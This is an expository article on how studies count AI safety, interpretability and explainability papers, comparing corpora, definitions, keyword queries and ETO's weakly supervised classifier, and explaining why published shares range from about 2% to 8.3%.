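# Counting interpretability and AI safety papers: methods, shares and growth

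## What is counted: interpretability, explainability and AI safety papers

Bibliometrics is the study of research through counts and other statistics of its publications. Several groups have used it to ask how much AI research concerns safety, roughly the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm. They have also asked how much of that safety work is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

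Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 2% to 8.3%. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), puts safety at about 2% of all AI research from 2018 to 2023, using data from ETO's Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, found that safety made up 6.4% of the papers that ten leading conferences accepted in 2025. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a dataset that accompanies the 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives 8.3% for two machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, in 2026.

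The highest figure is four times the lowest, and it is quite possible that nobody miscounted. Every such figure comes out of the same four steps:

1. Choose a corpus, the collection of papers to search.
2. Define the topic, with written rules for borderline papers.
3. Label the papers, whether by keyword, with a trained classifier or with a language model.
4. Divide the number of papers on the topic by a total, normally all the papers in the corpus for the same period.

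The corpus supplies the total as well as the papers on the topic, so changing it moves both halves of the fraction.

### Three overlapping terms

Explainability, also called explainable AI (XAI), covers methods that give people reasons for a model's outputs, usually after the fact. A typical example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in a 2016 paper. To explain one prediction, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model to those results, and the simple model's weights indicate which words or image regions mattered most. LIME needs no access to the inside of the network.

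Interpretability is research on how a model represents information and computes its outputs. One example is Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019), a small separate model trained to predict how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. Its inputs are the vectors that the language models ELMo and BERT produce internally for each word. If the probe predicts well, the vectors presumably carry information about syntax. Some researchers doubt this inference because the probe may itself have learned the grammar.

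Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the features and algorithms inside a network. A feature is a property that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a small subnetwork of linked features that performs one task. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits, and tried it on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The technique underneath is activation patching, which takes three runs:

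- The researcher runs the model on a clean input and stores its internal activations.
- The researcher runs it on a corrupted input, which spoils the answer.
- The researcher runs the corrupted input again, but swaps one or more of the stored activations back in.

If the right answer returns, the swapped component matters for the task. ACDC repeats such tests across the network to narrow it down to the parts needed for the task.

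*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says in brief that explainability answers the question "why?" and interpretability the question "how?", but usage in the literature is less consistent. The same survey places mechanistic interpretability inside explainable AI, as one of several research programmes. It also notes that language researchers used probes long before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability, and that many people now classify probing under that term. Other writers reserve "interpretable" for models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. The terms a paper uses are therefore a poor guide to the kind of work it contains.

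Whether any of this work counts as safety depends on how safety is defined, and there is no standard definition. ETO notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. It defines AI safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". An explanation that helps a doctor catch a faulty diagnosis clearly fits, and ETO lists explainability among the topics it includes, along with robustness and unwanted bias. This definition is broad enough that all three kinds of work can count.

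Silva defines safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This includes interpretability research that yields general insight into how models represent or reason, even if it studies a toy model. Silva classes explanations aimed at people affected by a decision as ethics. After-the-fact explanation of narrow or deployed models has a separate class, "Reliability and XAI", so that ordinary gains in reliability do not count as gains in safety. Under these rules, ACDC and the structural probe would probably count as safety, and LIME would not. The Tracker similarly includes interpretability in safety but excludes XAI.

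Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also treat interpretability as a safety concern and transparency towards affected people as an ethics concern, but they counted more explainability papers as safety than Silva did. Silva could check how much this matters because the two studies cover many of the same papers. Of 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as explainability and grouped with safety, Silva's first-pass classifier put 19% in safety, 45% in reliability and XAI, 18% in ethics and 18% in general machine learning.

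### Where the papers come from

The largest corpora are broad scholarly databases. The Research Almanac draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, which ETO maintains with its parent body, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus holds over 280 million articles and combines The Lens, arXiv, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It includes journal articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints from every discipline.

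The corpus does not come with its AI papers labelled, so ETO trained models on the subject tags of arXiv papers and used them to identify AI papers among all the other articles from 2010 onwards that have an English title or abstract. The resulting total includes a great deal of applied work. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10% of all AI research in that language. Few of those articles would be submitted to a machine learning conference, but ETO includes all of them in the denominator when it calculates safety's share of AI research.

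ETO leaves out unreleased research, which may include much military and commercial work. The Almanac also omits articles that exist only in Chinese. The newest papers arrive late, and ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete at any given time. This lag lowers recent counts and can also distort shares if some kinds of paper reach the sources sooner than others.

Scopus, a commercial database of abstracts and citations, is another broad corpus. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched it, including preprints, for their history of mechanistic interpretability. The search missed much of the early mechanistic work because it appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, which research databases do not list. This gap affects mechanistic interpretability more than most subjects.

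arXiv can also serve as a corpus in its own right. It is a free repository where researchers post preprints, papers that have usually not yet gone through peer review. Authors choose subject tags for their papers and arXiv's editors revise them where necessary, so a study can pull out the AI papers without training a classifier first. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used arXiv in this way to measure how varied AI research is. An arXiv corpus picks up work early and includes papers that conferences later reject. It misses anything that its authors never posted there, such as a company report or a blog post. Roytburg and Miller decided against arXiv, partly because its papers skip peer review and partly because so many of them appear again at conferences.

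The third option is to count the papers that selected conferences accepted. AI conferences publish full peer-reviewed papers, a role largely filled by journals in other sciences. The best known for machine learning are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a leading one for language research. Each conference's list is well defined and has a known total, which makes shares easy to compute, but the lists leave out a lot of research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that the three machine learning conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and acknowledges that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of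 safety research.

The number of papers at a conference depends on which tracks are counted. ACL has a companion publication, Findings, for papers that reviewers judge sound but that do not enter the main programme. ICML lists position papers, journal-track posters and workshops separately from its ordinary papers. Silva counted only main-track papers, excluding workshops, demonstrations, Findings and dataset tracks, and collected 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller included Findings, archival workshops, demonstrations and tutorials, and collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences over the same years, even though the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

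### One paper, several records

A single piece of research often has more than one record. If a team posts a preprint on arXiv in November 2023, revises it after review, and presents it at ICML in July 2024, a database that collects from both places will hold two entries for the same work. An extended journal version can add another. Papers can also go from a journal to a conference. The machine learning journal TMLR certifies some of its articles for presentation at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, as its *Accepted papers* shows.

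ETO removes duplicates automatically. It first strips accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts so that trivial differences disappear. It then treats two records as the same article in any of these cases:

- They agree on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign).
- They agree on one of those four, and also on the year or the authors' surnames.
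- Their titles and abstracts together are nearly identical as text, and the year is the same.

These rules should catch most pairs. Matching is hardest when a paper's authors change the title, rewrite the abstract and add references between versions. Retitling is common enough to matter. The Tracker's team, for example, could not retrieve the full text of 45 ICML 2026 papers because their titles had changed significantly before the final version. Matching is easier with a list such as the one on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, which gives the arXiv identifier, where there is one, beside each ICML paper's conference page.

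Duplicates bias a topic's share of papers only if they are more or less common in that topic than in others, for example because its researchers post preprints more often. If 10 of 100 papers are on safety, the true share is 10%. But if all 10 safety papers appear twice in the database and only half of the other 90 do, 20 of the 155 records are on safety, and the share rises to 13%.

When ETO merges records of the same paper, it keeps the earliest year. The imaginary paper above would count towards 2023 in the Merged Academic Corpus but 2024 in a conference list. This difference can affect comparisons of the timing of a surge across studies.

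### Measuring errors and growth

No labelling method is perfect, and two numbers describe how it fails. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled as on the topic that really are on it. Recall is the fraction of papers on the topic that the method finds. In symbols, where TP is the number of papers correctly labelled as on the topic, FP the number wrongly labelled as on it, and FN the number missed:

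precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

When a topic is rare, small error rates can greatly distort its measured share. For example, if 200 of 10,000 papers concern safety, the true share is 2%. A method that finds 160 of the 200 has a recall of 80%. If it also wrongly flags 100 of the other 9,800 papers, an error rate of about 1%, it labels 260 papers as safety. Its precision is then only 62%, and the measured share is 2.6%, which is 30% too high even though the method missed a fifth of the safety papers.

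Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other, and a sensible design can take advantage of this. Silva's first pass deliberately keeps doubtful papers because a second pass can remove papers that were wrongly included but can't recover those already dropped.

The remaining terms describe results. A count is the number of papers on a topic in a given period, and a share is that count divided by all papers in the corpus for the same period. A growth factor is the last year's value divided by the first year's. Growth factors are easy to confuse with percentage growth: the 312% growth that ETO reports for safety articles between 2018 and 2023 is a growth factor of 4.12, because the original 100% is still there. One must also say whether the factor belongs to the count or to the share, since the two can differ enormously:

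growth factor of the share = growth factor of the count / growth factor of the total

An invented conference shows how far apart they can get.

| | First year | Last year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Safety papers | 80 | 480 | 6 |
| Interpretability papers | 40 | 120 | 3 |
| Interpretability as a share of all papers | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| Interpretability as a share of safety papers | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |

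The number of interpretability papers tripled. The total number of papers at the conference also tripled, so interpretability's share of them did not change. Its share of safety papers halved, because the number of papers on other safety topics grew from 40 to 360. The trend in interpretability could therefore be accurately reported as growth, no change or decline, depending on the measure.

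## Counting papers by keyword

A keyword count, the simplest way to label papers, assigns a paper to a topic if particular words appear in its database record. It needs no training data, and other researchers can repeat it if the authors publish the query. But the result can depend as much on the choice of words as on what happened in the field.

### From term list to result

A keyword count starts with a list of terms. For CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, researchers started from three summaries of progress in AI safety and the papers those summaries cite. They chose three areas: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goal from people instead of having a programmer write it in. They then collected words and phrases that describe each area, leaving out any too broad for a search.

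A keyword list made this way uses the vocabulary of its source documents, so it may miss papers that use other words. CSET partly addressed this by using the keywords to find relevant groups of papers on a map that groups papers by citation. A paper can belong to a relevant group without containing any of the keywords.

The researcher then chooses which parts of each record to search. Searching titles alone produces few false hits but misses a lot of papers. A full-text search for "interpretability" finds more of them but also returns many irrelevant papers, such as one on classifying tumours that suggests interpretability as future work in its last paragraph. A common compromise is to search the title, abstract and author-supplied keywords.

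A query joins terms with AND and OR. Quotation marks require an exact phrase, and an asterisk stands for any ending, so safe* matches "safety", "safer" and "safest". For *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for papers with a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "reinforcement learning" together with safe*, robust* or align*. They added words for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. They ran the query on 1 November 2023 in Scopus and in Web of Science, another commercial index.

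After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by snowballing, which means starting from a few influential papers (11 in this case) and following the citations. They did this partly to pick up important preprints that the two indexes lack.

The last step is to check the results by hand. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened every title and abstract, then read the full text of the remaining papers. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow field. They kept 383 papers, about 14% of those collected.

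People who count papers usually check a random sample of the results instead of reading them all. If 90 of 100 sampled results are on the topic, precision is about 90%, give or take six percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because the results don't include the papers the query missed. Estimating it requires a separate list of papers known to be on the topic, perhaps the programme of a specialist workshop, and a count of how many the query returns.

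### Words with several meanings

That search has a low yield because "alignment" means different things in different fields. In AI safety, it means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In medical imaging, it means image registration, or lining up two scans of the same patient. Geneticists align DNA sequences, and other researchers align pictures with captions. All of these groups use machine learning, so adding "machine learning" to the query does not exclude them.

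A longer phrase such as "value alignment" excludes them, but it also excludes a paper on training chatbots from human preferences if the paper doesn't contain that phrase.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, "safe" usually describes a method that keeps within fixed limits or explores conservatively. A typical example is a robot arm that must never exceed a certain force while it learns. Papers that use the word this way are safety research in the ordinary engineering sense, but they may have little to do with misaligned or misused language models.

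Reading the papers does not settle whether such work should count. In the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept, safe reinforcement learning was one of four main clusters of terms. When they sorted the papers by type of risk, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for instance classifiers that must cope with mislabelled training data. They take this as evidence that AI safety is a broad field that continues older engineering work, with concern about existential risk only one part of it.

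The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a search for robust* is bound to return robustness papers. Hand screening can remove irrelevant results, but it can't correct for a query that favours some topics. Many of these papers would probably count as reliability research under the narrower rules Silva used.

### The 2020 count

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) tried to measure the whole field by keyword. They wrote a query for each of about a dozen topics and adjusted it in Scopus until roughly 90% of sampled results were on topic. They then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. The study covers papers from 1985 to 2019, with data from 26 January 2020.

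They preferred Scopus because Web of Science held too little on such a new field. Google Scholar held a great deal, including preprints, but the quality varied and its search tools were limited. They also had to drop some topics, such as verifiability, because they could not find a query that gave clean results. A keyword count can therefore omit a topic entirely if it lacks a distinctive vocabulary.

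The queries differed a lot in how much they demanded of a paper. These are some of them, in plain words:

| Topic | What a record had to contain |
|---|---|
| Explainability | "explainable", with "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" |
| Interpretability | "interpretable" or "interpretability", with "artificial intelligence" |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | "adversarial examples" |
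| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", with both "artificial" and "ethics" |
| Safe exploration (avoiding disasters while learning) | "safe exploration", with "AI" |
| Corrigibility (whether people can interrupt or correct a system) | "interruptibility" or "corrigibility", with both "AI" and "risk" |

Juric and colleagues found that safety research increased markedly from 2015. Interpretability, which they combined with XAI, contributed more to the growth than any other topic. AI ethics and adversarial robustness also grew strongly, as did value alignment, though from a much smaller base. Fairness and privacy grew only slightly, and there was hardly any work on AI policy before 2018. Juric and colleagues plotted the yearly counts for each topic but did not tabulate them, so the study gives a ranking but no exact growth factors.

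Interpretability in the sense of studying a model's insides probably accounts for little of that growth. The study does not separate interpretability from explainability, and both queries are broad. Except for AI privacy, the team searched all fields of each record, so a single "interpretable" almost anywhere in a record could be enough for a paper to be counted.

The papers' keywords support this. "Decision trees" appears 1,017 times across the collection, "fuzzy systems" 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times. The journal with the most technical safety papers is *Expert Systems with Applications*. Many of these papers seem to be applied machine learning whose authors mention that their model is easy to read. That work is useful, but it is not what most people now mean by interpretability research.

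Some of interpretability's lead over value alignment and safe exploration may come from the narrow queries used for those two topics. To be counted, a technical paper on value alignment had to mention ethics, and a reinforcement learning paper on safe exploration had to contain the abbreviation "AI", which many such papers have no reason to use.

The finding is more convincing for explainability alone. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only two papers from 2017 with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence", 22 from 2018, and rapid growth afterwards. That fits a surge in XAI at the end of the period Juric and colleagues studied.

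Juric and colleagues named value alignment as the most important topic in the long run, although it had few papers. They questioned how useful explanations would remain, since a plausible explanation can be wrong. They also listed weaknesses of their count: the queries could overestimate or underestimate a topic, the number of publishing outlets had grown, and they had not read all of the papers.

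### Counting exact phrases

A narrower kind of keyword count follows a single phrase from year to year. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give two such series for Web of Science:

| Phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Growth factor of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 | 2.1 |
| "mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 | 7.7 |

Mechanistic interpretability's apparent growth, more than three times as fast as XAI's, is measured from only three papers in 2022. If Web of Science had listed three more that year, the growth factor would be 3.8, and if one of the three were off topic, it would be 11.5. Three extra papers would not visibly change XAI's growth factor. Over the period, the number of papers published per year rose by 1,029 for XAI and by 20 for mechanistic interpretability.

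The survey is also unclear about which query produced the smaller series. It gives 23 as the 2024 result for "mechanistic interpretability" alone in one place, and for that phrase combined with "machine learning" in another. It also reports a total of 24 papers for the phrase on 17 April 2025, although the three years in the table add up to 35. A later search date might explain part of the difference, but the discrepancy matters with numbers this small.

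Small changes in wording also have large effects on the count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 publications from 2024 for "interpretable machine learning", 15 times the 64 they found for "interpretable artificial intelligence". Few readers would expect the two phrases to describe different fields. A search for "mechanistic interpretation" combined with "machine learning" returned five papers from 2024.

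Kowalska and Kwaśnicka name two errors they met in their searches, one of low recall and one of low precision. The low-recall error, "exclusion", is the loss of papers that belong to the topic but do not use its name, since many people who study the inside of networks may not know the label. Web of Science had this problem, returning accurate but sparse results.

A keyword search can also be too broad and return irrelevant papers. Biologists, physicists and engineers all use "mechanistic" to describe explanations of a system in terms of its parts and how they interact. Most of the survey's results from PubMed, a database of medical research, were not about the inside of neural networks. One paper, for example, combined machine learning with mechanistic models to study glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Finding the relevant papers would have required careful manual sorting, so the survey's charts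 exclude PubMed.

They searched Scopus for the charts, using two versions of the query. One was the bare phrase "mechanistic interpretability", which they judged too broad. The other added "machine learning" to exclude work from other disciplines. They attribute the gap between the two lines to the bare phrase's broadness, but this may be only partly right. The stricter query would also exclude a paper on circuits in a language model if it never used the words "machine learning". One can't tell how many of the papers returned only by the bare phrase were off topic without reading them.

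A keyword count can also use a single phrase to represent all safety research. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They found 608 records up to 20 June 2025. The annual count rose from 38 in 2020 to 86 in 2023 and 198 in 2024, a 5.2-fold increase in four years. The half-year figure for 2025 was already 120.

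The phrase search is a poor guide to the size of the field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports 370 safety papers from 2024 at three conferences, nearly twice as many as the phrase search found in all of Scopus. The most obvious reason for the gap is that a paper on jailbreaks or circuits need not contain either phrase, but the definitions also differ, and Scopus may not list every paper from those conferences. The 608 records also include 15 "conference reviews" (Scopus entries that list no author) and an erratum.

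The growth rate from a keyword search may be more trustworthy than the count itself. The number of records that Azmi and colleagues found rose from 19 in 2018 to 86 in 2023, a factor of 4.5. ETO's much larger count of safety articles grew by a factor of 4.12 over the same years. A search phrase that misses most of a field can still track its growth if the proportion it misses stays about the same. But the similarity between the two growth rates could be luck, because the smaller count started at only 19 papers.

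### Keyword counts at conferences

Keyword searches also work on conference lists, where the total number of papers is known. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts papers on "responsible AI", a wider category than safety, at six conferences. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI (the meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) are general conferences, while FAccT and AIES specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

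The number of responsible AI papers rose from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025, an increase of 19%. The report divides them into four subtopics, two of which matter most here:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 134 | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 | 3.0 |
| Security and safety | 168 | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 | 3.8 |

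The two subtopics grew by fairly similar factors over the whole period, but at different times. Transparency and explainability was the larger subtopic in 2023. It then shrank for a year and barely passed its 2023 level in 2025, while security and safety more than doubled.

Security and safety added the most papers, and Stanford HAI calls it the fastest-growing area. But privacy and data governance grew by a larger percentage between 2024 and 2025, 33% compared with 23% for security and safety. A paper can fall under more than one subtopic, so the four subtopic counts for 2025 add up to 1,756, which is more than the number of papers.

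The first row is not a count of interpretability papers. The report defines explainability as the ability to give an understandable reason for a system's outputs, and it includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system under transparency. Papers on circuits or features fit neither description well. Some may match the row's keywords anyway, while others may match only the safety keywords or none.

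The two specialist conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), allow a rough test of recall. Judging by their names, nearly everything they accept should concern responsible AI. The keywords matched 67% of the 2025 papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES. Some of the rest may be on subjects outside the four subtopics, such as labour or the environment. Even so, the search probably misses many relevant papers, and there is little reason to think it does better at general conferences, where authors are less likely to use the vocabulary of ethics.

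About 8% of the papers accepted at each of the four general conferences in 2025 were on responsible AI. According to Stanford HAI, this share has stayed flat since 2019, although AAAI's fell from around 13% in 2024. The number of responsible AI papers across all six conferences grew 4.6-fold over the same six years, so most of that growth came from the conferences getting larger.

### Counts on arXiv

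A search of arXiv should suit interpretability better than a search of Web of Science, because so much machine learning research appears on arXiv first. However, the total for calculating a share is difficult to choose, because a paper can appear in several categories. Every arXiv paper has one primary category, such as cs.LG for machine learning, cs.CL for language or cs.AI for artificial intelligence in general, and authors can cross-list it in others.

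Suppose 100 papers have cs.LG as their primary category and 60 of them are cross-listed in cs.AI. Adding the two category totals gives 160 papers. If 10 of the 100 are on interpretability and a search counts each of them once, their share comes out at 6% instead of 10%. Counting each arXiv identifier only once solves the problem. Counting only primary categories also solves it, but then a paper's inclusion depends on which category its authors put first.

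The choice of category also affects trends. MoClaw, an AI vendor, counted submissions from 2018 to 2025 and found that cs.AI grew the most, by a factor of 13.2, although cs.LG was the largest AI category. A topic whose count grew tenfold in that time would have lost about a quarter of its share of cs.AI, but its share of a slower-growing category could have risen.

arXiv's rules have changed too. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would accept review articles and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. Before that, authors could post them straight away. If such papers make up a larger part of safety research than of other topics, the new rule will lower safety's share of arXiv even if researchers write as much about it as before. Any series that runs across that date needs a check for a break.

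The AI Safety Research Tracker team has an experimental arXiv trend line on its website. Its post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives no figures for the line and lists a proper extension to arXiv preprints as future work.

Even a phrase for a particular technique, such as "sparse autoencoder", can match papers from outside interpretability. In interpretability, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use it to separate the unrelated concepts that a single neuron may respond to. But researchers trained sparse autoencoders for other purposes, such as learning useful features from images, long before mechanistic interpretability adopted them. Anyone counting the phrase would have to separate the two uses, at least for the earlier years.

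### When the label spreads

Counting papers that contain a phrase can mislead, even if the phrase has only one meaning, when authors change how often they use it. For example, researchers might publish 100 papers every year on the inner workings of language models, with the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" appearing in five of them in the first year and in 50 two years later. A search for the phrase would show tenfold growth, even though the number of papers on the topic had not changed.

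The real figures probably reflect some of this. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe describe several uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest technical use requires a claim about cause and effect inside the model, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a particular community of researchers, or loosely to interpretability as a whole. They also trace how language researchers already working on interpretability came to adopt the newer term.

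Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe friction between the same two communities. Language researchers at first accused the newcomers of rediscovering existing methods. If people in an established field take up a new name for what they already do, part of the rise from 3 papers to 23 is relabelling. The published counts don't show how large a part. One way to find out would be to collect papers that use a given technique, such as probing, and record what proportion contain the new phrase each year.

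A keyword can also spread beyond its original topic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better, and safety researchers helped develop it to align AI systems. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an arXiv count as a rough measure of work on the technique. The count rises 71-fold, from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The post attributes this to RLHF becoming standard practice in machine learning and ceasing to be a safety topic. A keyword search for safety papers that included "RLHF" would show a large increase, but much of it would come from papers about making chatbots more useful.

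## The Research Almanac's estimate that safety is about 2% of AI research

The Research Almanac's estimate that safety makes up about 2% of AI research comes from a trained classifier, which ETO built for the Almanac and ran on the English-language AI articles in the Merged Academic Corpus. Because a trained classifier learns from examples, it can recognise a safety paper that contains none of the usual phrases.

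### What ETO counts as safety

ETO's definition starts from the difference between laboratory and real-world conditions. A system that passes its developers' tests may later face unfamiliar data or deliberate attacks. ETO made the definition broad on purpose, but its conditions exclude much loosely related work.

An article counts only if safety is its main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough. The connection to safe operation must also be direct. An article about a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, would not count, even though the variant might make systems more accurate and so a little more robust. An article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not count either.

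Developers rarely write down exactly what they intend a system to do, so ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under this assumption, illegal racial discrimination by a credit-scoring system is a fault, and research on correcting it is safety research.

These are the main rules of thumb:

| Normally included | Normally excluded |
|---|---|
| Robustness to malicious inputs, noise or unfamiliar data | General improvements in accuracy or efficiency |
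| Explainability | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their training data | Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas |
| Monitoring and control of AI systems | Most public policy research |
| Testing in the setting where people use the system | Surveys and bibliometric studies of safety research |
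| AI systems that work well alongside people | Use of AI against problems elsewhere, such as crime |

The criteria include methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values, but not arguments that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory. They also include governance measures that affect how a system performs. Policy research is usually excluded because it deals with developers' incentives, and articles whose subject is unclear are left out.

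The list includes explainability but not interpretability. An annotator who applied the directness condition strictly could reject a study of circuits in a toy model because its link to any deployed system is only indirect, though the study would qualify under Silva's rules.

### How the classifier works

The method is weak supervision, which trains a model on labels produced by rough rules, so that people need to read only a small part of the data. ETO went through these steps:

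1. Staff collected AI articles from the corpus, along with recent articles from conferences, workshops and repositories related to safety. They read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each as safety or not.
2. They added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and divided the whole set into 15% for development, 15% for validation and 70% for training.
3. Using the development set, they wrote labelling functions, simple rules that vote on whether an article concerns safety. They selected rules with a precision of at least 74%. The documentation describes 83 rules in all.
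4. They combined the votes into a "weak" label for each article in the training set.
5. They trained a model on the weak labels by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability that an item belongs to a class.
6. They tested the model on the validation set, then ran it on the corpus.

Suppose one rule adds a vote for "safety" if an abstract contains "distribution shift" (a change in the data between training and use), and another adds a vote for "not safety" if the title contains "crop yield". A paper on predicting crop yields under distribution shift gets one vote each way. Snorkel, the system behind the platform that ETO used, was designed to handle such conflicts. It estimates how reliable each rule is from how often it agrees with the others, and weights the votes by that estimate. ETO's rules covered 99% of the development set, with an average of about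 five votes per article, and conflicted on 10.5% of articles.

This method saves a lot of reading, but it still has the problems of keyword counting. Of the 83 rules, 69 match particular words, venues or dates, and the other 14 use groups of articles with similar wording. The trained model can go beyond the rules by picking up other words that tend to appear in the same papers, but its safety labels still depend largely on terms that ETO chose.

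ETO's rules used publication year as one of their clues, which could affect trends. If recent articles get extra votes for being recent, the rules themselves produce part of the measured growth. ETO doesn't report how many rules use the year or how much they affect the results.

The safety classifier may also be out of date. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024), a paper on CSET's other classifiers, warns that keyword queries can go stale, and keyword rules could too. ETO's log of major changes lists no retraining of the safety classifier since the Almanac launched in May 2023. Safety researchers have adopted a good deal of new vocabulary since then, so the classifier may miss some of their papers.

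### How accurate the labels are

On the validation set, ETO measured a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. For every 100 true safety articles, the classifier would miss 20 and wrongly add 29, so its count would be only about 9% too high.

That correction is invalid because the validation set doesn't resemble the whole corpus. ETO also reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and 82.5% on average for safety and non-safety articles. These figures imply that about 31% of the validation articles were on safety, and that the classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the rest as safety. If it made errors at the same rate on ordinary AI papers, it would have labelled more than 13% of all AI research as safety.

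The actual result was 2% or 3%, so the classifier must reject ordinary papers much more reliably than the near misses that ETO's staff had gathered. ETO gives no precision for a random sample of the corpus, so it is unknown how much more reliably. In the latest data, each 0.5% of non-safety articles wrongly flagged adds about 9,000 to a count of roughly 56,000.

The human labellers also disagreed with each other. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and their labels matched the first set 75% of the time. If about 31% of those articles were on safety, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time.

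By the same calculation as before, the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the validation articles. The comparison is loose because the samples differ, but it suggests that the classifier reproduced ETO's reading of the definition better than ETO's colleagues did, and that the definition creates more uncertainty than the classifier.

Aiken and colleagues report similar F1 scores for classifying research on safety (76%), cybersecurity (77%) and chip design (79%). Their classifier for research on developing large language models scored 93%. It used a language model to read each title and abstract, and its topic is probably also easier to recognise.

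### Three editions of the count

ETO updates the Almanac as new data arrive, and each update covers a six-year period. Entries marked with an asterisk are estimates calculated from ETO's country tables.

| Period | Safety articles | Growth in safety | All AI articles | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | about 1.2 million | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | – | about 2% |
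| 2019–2024 | about 56,000* | – | about 1.84 million* | about 3%* |

The safety figures in the first row come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, and the AI total from ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The second row comes from ETO's follow-up a year later.

For 2019–2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies a world total of about 56,000. If the 21% is rounded from a figure between 20.5% and 21.5%, the total could be between 55,000 and 57,700. The figures for Germany lower the upper limit to 57,500.

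ETO lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, or 25% of the total, so the same method gives about 1.84 million AI articles, with a range of 1.80 to 1.88 million. Safety's share is then 3.1%, or between 2.9% and 3.2% allowing for rounding. ETO's medicine figures provide a rougher check. Nearly 200,000 articles at roughly 10% of the total imply about 2 million AI articles and a safety share of 2.8%.

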